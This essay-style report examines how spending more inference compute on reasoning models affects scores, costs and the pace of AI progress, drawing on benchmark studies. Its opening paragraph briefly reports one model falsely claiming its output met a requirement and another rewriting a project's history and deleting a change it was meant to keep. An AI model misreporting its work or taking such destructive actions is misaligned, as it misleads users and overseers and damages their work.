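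More thinking can also help when a model has to check its own answers. The models' AIME scores rose with effort even though nobody told them whether their answers were right. In mathematics, a model can often substitute a result back into the problem or solve it a second way. More checking is less useful when the model tests the wrong thing. In one TerminalBench task, Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the grader's test for that requirement, while Sol's low-effort run passed. In another, the model GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote a project's history and deleted a change it was supposed to preserve.

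Without a check on its answers, a model still benefits from more deliberation until it can no longer tell a better answer from a worse one, when its score levels off. An accumulation of errors likewise limits the range over which deliberation helps, but doesn't eliminate the benefit.

Being able to check answers also determines whether users can avoid paying for unnecessary effort. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort setting, the average cost could reach 42 times the cost at the lowest setting. For Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, it rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task, partly because the agent called the model 28 times instead of 15, and each call added the cost of rereading a growing record. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. On one set of easy tasks, Luna made four times as many calls with no reasoning as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

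Models are not good at choosing their own reasoning setting. When Sun and colleagues asked them to pick one from the task description, they had no consistent advantage over a random choice. A simple policy called laddering did better. It starts at the lowest setting and retries at the highest only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. In the researchers' data, it could not solve fewer tasks than top effort alone, because it counts every success from the top setting and adds those from the lowest. Compared with always using top effort, laddering cut the median model's cost by 25% on AIME, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the cleaned SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, it lowered costs for four models and raised them for four others, including an 88% increase for a DeepSeek model.

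For a fairer test, Sun and colleagues compared laddering on DeepSWE with policies that also allow a second attempt after a failure. These are the results for Sol:

| First attempt, then retry after failure | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Extra high, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Laddering gets most of the benefit of two high-effort attempts for less than two thirds of the price, provided there is a reliable way to tell whether the first attempt succeeded. Weinberger and Hozez simulated a similar policy that raised effort when the agent's own run showed signs of difficulty, which happened on about two thirds of their hard problems. With Sonnet 5, the policy did about as well as always using extra high effort, but with Opus 5 it did worse than always using low effort.

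## Did the ability to use long reasoning arrive as a jump?

Nearly all the curves so far describe models that had already learned to reason at length, so they do not show that this ability arrived gradually. In terms of the toy model, deliberation could be a matter of degree today even if it began as a switch that developers turned on in 2024.

People often state this objection as the claim that no amount of inference compute would let GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, solve competition mathematics. Taken literally, the claim is false. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that printed random numbers in that range would hit the right one at least once in 1,000 tries about 63% of the time. Repeated sampling also helped a Pythia model with about a tenth as many parameters as GPT-2 reach 57% on another set of mathematics problems.

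The claim is much stronger for long chains of thought, where it applies to far better models than GPT-2. According to a 2025 Epoch AI essay on reasoning models, the original GPT-4 gained little from being asked to think longer, and better prompts soon stopped helping. After o1-preview appeared, Epoch researchers tried to match its GPQA score by having GPT-4o revise its answers or vote among many of them. The Decoder, a news site, reported that o1's advantage probably had causes besides the extra inference compute. Customers could already buy plenty of compute before September 2024, but the models could do little with it in a single chain of thought.

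GPT-2 may have lacked only the right training, and a model of its size might do far better after learning to reason. If so, the training supplied the ability, and the question is how large a step that training was.

### A bend in the record

If the step was large, measures of AI progress should depart from their earlier trends around the release of o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests this on four measures.

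| Measure | What it tracks | Best-predicting curve |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | Length of task that a model completes half the time | Separate lines |
| Combined mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, practice AIME exams and MathArena | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding tasks with five submissions and no outside tools | One straight line |

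The mathematics index has to put easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch did this with a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Epoch used a variant of the formula for WeirdML V2.

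Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Two others were a line with at most one bend and a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five curved upwards at different rates: a line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch compared the curves on data not used to fit them. For time horizons, it first fitted each curve to results up to January 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. It then repeated the test, adding one result to the fit each time, until the data ran out. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the six months after the fitted data. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only record-setting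 models or only the main numbered releases of three companies, and the broad conclusions held each time.

On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started above the existing trend and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. There was also only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably.

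The evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a jump, because several smooth, upward-curving fits also predicted well on individual measures. Epoch cannot say which change caused the acceleration, because within a few months developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and began releasing models that write out their reasoning. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both, and a program can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may have accelerated less.

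A faster trend is also different from a discontinuity. Suppose a measure has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new kind of model starts five points above that trend and gains 25 points a year. The initial jump equals six months of progress at the old rate. After two years, the measure is 35 points above the old trend, or three and a half years ahead of it. The steeper slope accounts for 30 of those points.

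Part of the steeper slope may come from a one-time opportunity. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the first stage, where a model learns to predict text, as for everything afterwards. Developers could therefore increase reinforcement learning tenfold while adding little to total training compute. Ord calculates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that if reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase brings it to only 10%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. Epoch AI replied that reinforcement learning methods had probably become more efficient since o1, and cited an experiment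 in which a newer algorithm gained more than twice as much as an older one from each increase in training compute.

### The step in years

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the step by asking how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they assumed was GPT-4o with reasoning training. They fitted an S-curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models. They then used the curve to find the compute corresponding to o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute.

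For o1 at high effort on GPQA Diamond, the estimated gain was equivalent to using about nine times as much training compute. Estimates for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the actual increase was much smaller, with the reasoning models using less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites a similar figure for DeepSeek-R1. Its reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost roughly $1 million, about a fifth of the cost of pre-training its base model (the model before reasoning training).

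AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity requires converting this gain into years of earlier progress. Ord estimates that pre-training compute grew about a hundredfold with each GPT generation. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out almost three years apart, so compute grew roughly fivefold a year, and a ninefold gain equals about 16 months of progress. People who also count better algorithms often put growth before reasoning models at tenfold a year, which makes the gain equal to about 11 months. Even the highest estimate of the gain, a hundredfold, equals less than three years. The definition also subtracts the time the step took, which lowers all these figures.

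By this measure, the arrival of reasoning models was a real but small discontinuity. It was much smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for in the history of computer chess, and smaller still than the century-sized jumps in its other trends. This is in large part because the field was already moving so quickly that even a major invention equals only a year or so of ordinary progress. Ho and Berg think the gain was plausibly larger than the one from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks.

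The figure could be much larger for a particular skill. On practice AIME exams, models without reasoning training were improving slowly, so the same rise in score represents more years of their progress. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pre-training equivalent four times as high on those exams as on GPQA Diamond. The estimates are rough. They depend on guesses about which model preceded which, they rise with the number of tokens the reasoning model may use, and they may understate the gain because they ignore other improvements. Some of the equivalents also correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

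On the missing-piece argument, other abilities depend on long reasoning, so adding it should improve nearly all of them. Ho and Berg's survey gives this some support. Reasoning models showed essentially no gain over their non-reasoning counterparts on only about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch had scores for both, and they gained more than five points on most of the others. But they improved little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks also favour questions with clear answers, where reasoning training works best.

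### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning may have taught models to solve problems they could not solve before, or it may only have made them succeed more often on problems they had rarely solved. In the second case, the models already had the ability before this training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by measuring coverage before and after training. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should still be ahead when both models get hundreds of attempts. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

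| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the first score and slightly lowered the second. The researchers found the same pattern on programming and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that models trained this way get their abilities from the base model and cannot exceed it. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did surpass its own base model.

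This method counts lucky guesses as successes. The AIME coverage curves run to 1,024 attempts, enough for random guessing to hit most of the answers, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

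Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding correct answers can improve the reasoning if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. They assume that some attempts in each group succeed and others fail. The proof explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, but not how a model first reaches a sound solution to a problem.

That assumption often fails on hard problems. A common training algorithm generates a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt by how far its reward is from the group's average. If all the attempts fail, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per group, this happens 43% of the time if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 99% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance.

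Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a way around this. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average coverage at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore move the limit, although in this study the first successful solutions came from the stronger model.

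In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) gave small models new abilities without a teacher, by using reinforcement learning to extend what the models could already do weakly. They pre-trained the models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, raised the share of problems beyond the original range that they solved at least once in 128 attempts. On problems within that range, it raised only the single-attempt score. Training on problems that were far too hard did not produce the same gains. In a related test, the models learned to reason about a new kind of subject matter if it made up at least 1% of their pre-training data, but not if it made up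 0.1% or less.

### Four tokens in a hundred

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the added ability in the text that models write. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they ran a small base model alongside a version trained with reinforcement learning. They used the trained model's next token wherever the two models preferred different ones, and the base model's everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The average answer also grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200.

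Even making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later tokens borrowed from the trained model, so the trained model had learned where to change course, not just which words to use.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by adjusting the base model's internal activity. They pushed it towards behaviours such as checking a result or backtracking, at moments chosen using the trained model. This closed about 76% of the gap between base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap between base models and versions trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Both experiments ran the trained model at every step, so neither shows that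 a base model could get these results alone.

A stronger claim is that base models need no further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reported that a base model could match one trained with reinforcement learning on single attempts if software favoured the answers that the base model rated as most probable. The method raises each answer's probability to a power, so with a power of four, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried it, it added two to four points on an easier mathematics test but did no better on AIME problems than taking the most probable token each time. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that aiming for this reweighted distribution beats simpler sampling only if the base model already suits the task reasonably well.

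Base models evidently had much of what long reasoning requires, but they used it too rarely and at the wrong moments. This is evidence against the idea that training supplied something completely absent before. Users may still see a new ability if a correct solution goes from appearing once in 256 attempts to once in three, because the rarer solution is almost useless without a way to recognise it. Most of these experiments also used small models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that further reinforcement learning has let models complete tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute.

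### Better thinking or longer thinking?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord asked how much of the gain comes from better reasoning at a given length and how much from longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at various output lengths and used it to estimate its score at the length of the older model's answers. The gap between this estimate and the older model's score is the gain from training at equal length. He attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning, with chains up to 30 times as long.

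| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg attributed about half of the newer model's gain to training and half to thinking, because they treated its score with thinking switched off as the effect of training alone. Ord points out that even with thinking off, the newer model produced about twice as much text as the older one.

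Ord's division of the gain between training and longer chains depends on counting training first. Suppose we instead let the older model write 30 times as much before any further training, and its MATH score rose by only two points. We would then attribute the other 32 points to training. This problem is common when factors multiply each other, and it is why Ord's figures don't refute the objection about GPT-2. Most of the gain came through longer chains, but the chains were useful only because of the training.

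The evidence also comes from one pair of models, which may differ in other ways. The division between what a model can do quickly and what requires long reasoning can also shift, because developers can train later models on the successful reasoning chains of earlier ones. Epoch's 2025 essay mentions that Grok-3 did well on AIME problems without its reasoning mode, which suggests that it had learned from the output of reasoning models. In that case, a model became able to do quickly what had first required long chains.

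By Ord's figures, the new model was only four to nine points better when answers stayed the same length. Users willing to pay for chains 30 times as long saw a rise of 34 points on MATH and 49 on the practice AIME, but they could also choose any length in between. Later training seems to have raised performance at a given length in smaller steps. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and OpenAI's charts show an improvement roughly equal to giving o1 three times as many tokens. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was of similar size on two other benchmarks.

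### How long a chain stays useful

Models that learned to reason also did not all gain the same ability to use long reasoning. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) drew many answers from eight open models on AIME and GPQA problems and compared each model's shorter chains of reasoning with its longer ones. On the harder half of the problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 61% of the time with short chains and 48% with long ones. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the figures were 22% and 45%. On easier problems, every model was right more often with short chains.

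Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method. R1 was trained with GRPO, an algorithm with a known bias related to answer length, while Qwen3's developers used a variant intended to stay stable over long chains. This explanation is plausible but goes beyond the data. The models also differ in size and training material, and the researchers did not set the length of the chains, so a long chain may mean the model was having difficulty with the problem. The researchers say three reasoning models benefit from longer chains on hard problems, but only Qwen3-32B gained much. GPT-OSS-120B gained five points, and a smaller model trained to imitate R1 gained one.

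If the explanation is right, developers can increase the length at which a chain stops being useful. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets on long tasks supports this. The first reasoning models could use chains perhaps 30 times as long as their predecessors', and over several generations of models developers have reached agents that work productively through tens of millions of tokens.

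## Does paying more for inference make progress more gradual?

A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over everyone who later uses the model. Reasoning costs money at every use, so a chain of thought 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much per question. This recurring cost is the basis of an argument that AI progress will be gradual.

Suppose developers can reach a given score either by training a better model or by letting the current one think longer. Then anyone willing to pay for a hundred times the usual inference compute can see roughly what a later model will do at the usual price. A new ability first appears at a cost greater than its value, then gets cheaper. People who watch the expensive demonstrations get advance warning, and the early economic effects are small because few customers can afford the ability. This could not happen with the switch in the toy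 model, because no amount of spending would have produced any output before year 8.

How much warning people get depends on how much training a given amount of extra inference can replace.

### The exchange rate

The usual starting point is Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which predates reasoning models. It estimated that developers could cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) writes that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten.

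Developers can also spend more on training to save on inference by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than would be best if training were the only cost. Epoch estimates that a developer could match Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, with a smaller model by using 100 times as much compute for training. Overtraining is one way an expensive ability later becomes cheap. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would be best for training alone.

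He made his more recent estimate of the exchange rate during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, and he wanted to know whether people could get around it by using more inference compute. He grouped published results by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens for the test, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

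Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his two token counts differ by a factor of 14. Either figure falls within Epoch's range. Compute may increase by less than the number of tokens, because models with less training are usually smaller and do less computation per token. Epoch found that the compute for one inference was usually close to the square root of the training compute. By that rule, each of the weaker models' tokens would need about a third as much compute, so 14 times the tokens would need only four or five times the compute. But the comparison mixes models of different ages. A recent model may do well with little training compute because its developers had better methods, which would make inference compute look like a better substitute for training compute than it is.

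We can use Ord's version of the rate to estimate how far ahead a large inference budget lets people see. The table uses progress speeds of fivefold a year for pre-training compute alone and tenfold a year with better algorithms included, both from earlier in the discussion of reasoning models.

| Extra inference compute | Equivalent extra pre-training compute | Lead at fivefold a year | Lead at tenfold a year |
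|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 to 10 times | 9 to 17 months | 6 to 12 months |
| 100 times | 10 to 100 times | 17 to 34 months | 1 to 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 30 to 1,000 times | 26 to 52 months | 18 months to 3 years |

The bottom row is probably optimistic because training and inference compute can replace each other only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla plotted training compute against inference compute for combinations that gave similar scores, and the points form a rough L. Near the corner, more of one kind of compute can make up for less of the other, but along the arms it can't, however much a developer adds. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* puts the range over which the tradeoff works at "often a few orders of magnitude".

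In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores eventually levelled off for models from every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. AISI's two oldest models also levelled off early on FrontierMath. Some abilities of future models will therefore be out of reach of today's models at any price. The missing-piece argument concerns these abilities, so previews cannot rule out the kind of jump described in it. Previews make progress more gradual only where paying for more inference can get the new ability from the current model.

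### Puzzles at $4,560 each

The best-known expensive preview came in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. With 1,024 samples, o3 used an average of 57 million tokens per puzzle.

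In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord put o3's cost at about $3,000 a puzzle, for work that an untrained person would do for $3. Epoch's figures suggested that better algorithms cut the compute needed by about a factor of three each year, while the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.4. Together they lower costs about fourfold a year, which would close the thousandfold gap in five years. Ord concluded that OpenAI had given people "a glimpse" of what would be possible at ordinary cost in 2030. Allowing for uncertainty, his best guess was that AI systems would beat o3's score at human cost in less than six years.

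It took about 14 months. The later figures below come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on these puzzles. ARC Prize has recalculated o3's cost using the later price of o3-pro, so it is now above $3,000.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early o3, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Early o3, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
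| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | By February 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |

Opus 4.6 beat o3's score at a cost per puzzle below both Ord's $3 and the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. Vahdati and colleagues use a stricter standard of 30 to 60 cents, the median wage for one or two minutes of work. Gemini 3 Flash cost less than that but scored slightly below o3. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% by July 2026, at a negligible cost per puzzle.

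Ord's guess of less than six years was correct, but his five-year estimate assumed a fourfold fall each year, which was far too slow. He had warned that algorithms for inference might improve at a different rate from algorithms for training. Ruiloba Portilla calculated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. The median fall was 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a different average that leaves out a group distorted by o1's very high price. At those rates, a thousandfold fall takes between 19 and 25 months.

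Vahdati and colleagues are less impressed by the falling cost of the puzzles, because they attribute the 390-fold drop from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro mostly to fewer parallel samples and see little sign of more efficient reasoning. But when o3 was run with six samples instead of 1,024, its cost fell to $26 and its score fell by 12 points. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much as the six-sample run and scored 15 points higher. If it used far fewer than 1,024 samples, as the survey supposes, a better model made up for the missing samples, which is the kind of substitution we would expect from the preview argument.

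The timing also fits the exchange rate reasonably well. ARC Prize reports that the larger setting used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. At the low end of Ord's range, with progress of tenfold a year, that much extra compute should give a lead of about 13 months. GPT-5.2 Pro passed the larger setting's score after 12 months, at a lower cost than the smaller setting.

A single set of puzzles is not much evidence, and OpenAI had trained the early o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. Later developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 54.2%. Expensive results on that set gave less warning of better, cheaper ones. Early in 2026, a system that combined models from three companies reached 72.9% at $38.90 a puzzle, and by February Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62.

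It is harder to say whether anyone could have previewed o3 itself. ARC Prize called its result a "step-function increase", since the best scores of earlier GPT models had risen only from 0% to 5% in four years. It also said that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced the same results. Still, Vahdati and colleagues list a system built on GPT-4o that reached 50% with elaborate prompting, and ARC Prize notes that crude enumeration of possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier. These scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but they suggest that people who used more than a single direct answer could have foreseen part of the rise.

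### When efficiency itself jumps

Rapidly falling costs are a problem for the preview argument. Vahdati and colleagues fit a line to the puzzle results and found that each tenfold increase in cost adds about 15 points. Someone may find a method that needs only a hundredth of the inference compute to get the same results. By that fit, a customer could then suddenly gain about 30 points without spending more.

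If a new method suddenly provided a hundred times as much useful computation for the same price, abilities that someone had already bought at the old price would become much cheaper, but the abilities themselves would not be a surprise. A developer who kept spending the same amount, however, might reach abilities that nobody had seen at any price. Log-linear returns do not prevent this, because they describe one method at a time.

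However, the jump might be fairly small when measured in years of earlier progress. If costs are falling 73-fold a year, a hundredfold gain equals about 13 months of progress, similar to the estimates for the arrival of reasoning models. At Ord's fourfold rate, it would equal more than three years. The puzzle record also doesn't show a single leap, since between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, outside researchers had built systems that solved 77.1% of puzzles for $3.97 each and 79.6% for $8.42.

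### Fewer copies at a higher price

In his governance report, Ord considers what happens if most future gains come from using more inference compute after a model's release, while the underlying models improve slowly. Developers could then run fewer copies of a model. The chips used to train a large model can later run many copies of it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates "millions". If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute to reach the same ability, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day the model is ready. Alternatively, the developer could run the same number of copies a hundred times more slowly. Amodei expected such systems to work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so this slowdown might leave them no faster than people, or slower.

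If matching people at a job takes a lot of inference compute, the first systems to do it might cost more than people. Ord contrasts this with a system whose ability came entirely from pre-training, which might cost much less than human labour from the start. Its owner could make large profits, buy more chips with them and run more copies. High inference costs would delay that feedback loop, giving researchers time to study the system's safety and policymakers time to see what it does before it had transformed much.

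How long this period lasts depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a developer could run a million copies of a model at ordinary cost, but only 10,000 at a hundred times the cost per copy. If costs fall fourfold a year, it will take more than three years before the developer can run a million of the more expensive copies on the same chips. If they fall 50-fold a year, which Ruiloba Portilla cites as Epoch's median estimate for falling prices, it will take 14 months, which is enough time for a research project but would be quick for a new law.

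The period is also useful only if someone pays for the demonstrations. At list prices, o3's larger run on 100 puzzles cost $456,000. If a project takes $1,000 of compute at ordinary effort, a preview with a hundred times the compute costs $100,000 per attempt, and estimating the success rate reliably takes many attempts. Large developers can afford this, but most outside researchers cannot. Developers may also keep the results private. Ord expects governments to know less about the best systems if companies use most of their extra inference compute internally to train the next model.

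High costs may not hold back someone who needs only a few answers. Ord notes that a user can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy one, whereas a larger model costs more to run on everything. High inference costs make stealing a model for commercial use less attractive, since the thief still has to pay for the chips. But a group seeking help with a biological weapon could spend its whole budget on a handful of questions, and more models would be capable enough to help. That group would gain the dangerous ability as soon as the expensive version was available, even if ordinary customers were slow to adopt it.

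### Rising bills or larger tasks?

People disagree about whether the first capable systems really are expensive compared with the workers they might replace. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) addresses this question.

He calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. If the time horizon and the cost per task both triple, the agent stays equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster than the time horizon, the record-setting results become less and less practical.

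Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart of each model's time horizon against the money spent per task. At each model's most economical point, an hour's work cost about 40 cents with Grok 4 and $40 with o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply near each model's limit, to $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's headline trend. Among other weaknesses, he noted that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, which may have made these models look several times too expensive.

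In a February 2026 post, Redwood Research replied by distinguishing between spending more because tasks are larger and spending more relative to human cost. Only the second brings AI closer to being uneconomical. If a model does a one-hour task for $6 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $60, the cost rises tenfold, but both cost 5% of an engineer's pay at $120 an hour. The post suspected that most progress in 2025 came from doing larger tasks at a similar cost relative to humans, with some exceptions, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrated the idea with made-up data, so they could not establish whether this was true.

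Ord agreed that the distinction had some merit. He pointed out that METR's curves begin even more favourably than the post assumed, because time horizons at first grow faster than cost. But he said that newer models were not always cheaper than older ones at a given horizon, and that both the most economical point and the limit could still become more expensive per hour. The post's author replied that METR had cut off the same long runs at different budgets instead of starting a new run for each budget, and Ord accepted this point.

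METR records the number of tokens used in each run and the time a person needs for the task, so with token prices we can calculate the run's cost as a share of human pay. For successful runs near each model's 50% time horizon, the median share for recent leading models is about 3%, and it has not risen as horizons have grown. Even if spending is capped at 1/32 of human cost, the time horizon still doubles about every three months.

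Ord's method gives much higher figures because it uses the budget a model needs to reach its time horizon, which is more than it spends on a typical task of that length. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. It needed a budget of over $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range, because the horizon estimate also depends on successes at much longer tasks. At a horizon of 1.6 hours, that budget is more than $6 an hour, while $1.29 for a task of that length is about 80 cents an hour.

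The 3% figure is probably too low, because models are likely to succeed more often on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed runs raises the cost, especially for o1 and o3, but still produces no upward trend. Even if an agent fails half the time, so that a user pays for two attempts per success, the cost is only about 6% of a person's pay, plus the cost of checking the work. On the present evidence, Redwood Research's explanation is better for software tasks.

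This weakens Ord's expectation that the first systems to match people at a job will be expensive. It was true of o3 on the puzzles, but agents were already far cheaper than engineers when they first completed METR's longer tasks half the time. In such cases, people get an early look at future capabilities only if someone chooses to spend more. A user paying 3% of the human cost could spend about 33 times as much before matching that cost. By Ord's exchange rate, this would be worth 6 to 33 times the pre-training compute, or roughly one to two years of growth at fivefold a year. But METR tries to run its agents until their scores level off, which happens well before they cost as much as a person, so simply extending those runs would probably reveal little more.

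## Can unspent inference compute cause a sudden gain?

An inference overhang requires more than the money to buy extra compute. For unspent compute to cause a sudden gain, the score must still be rising at the largest compute budget anyone has tried, someone must have chips to move to the task, and ordinary users must be using far less than that budget.

Whether scores keep rising with more tokens depends on the type of task. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that the newest ones scored even higher with more than 100 million. On HealthBench, scores stopped rising after 16,000 tokens, so known methods leave no overhang there. Large developers have the chips for more inference, since they can use the same ones for training and inference. It is harder to find out how much compute users devote to each task. Benchmark budgets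 give a rough idea, and McFadyen and colleagues used budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such an overhang in June 2024, three months before o1's release. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens and several months to millions. A model that could use millions of tokens well would be like a smart person who had months instead of minutes to work on a problem.

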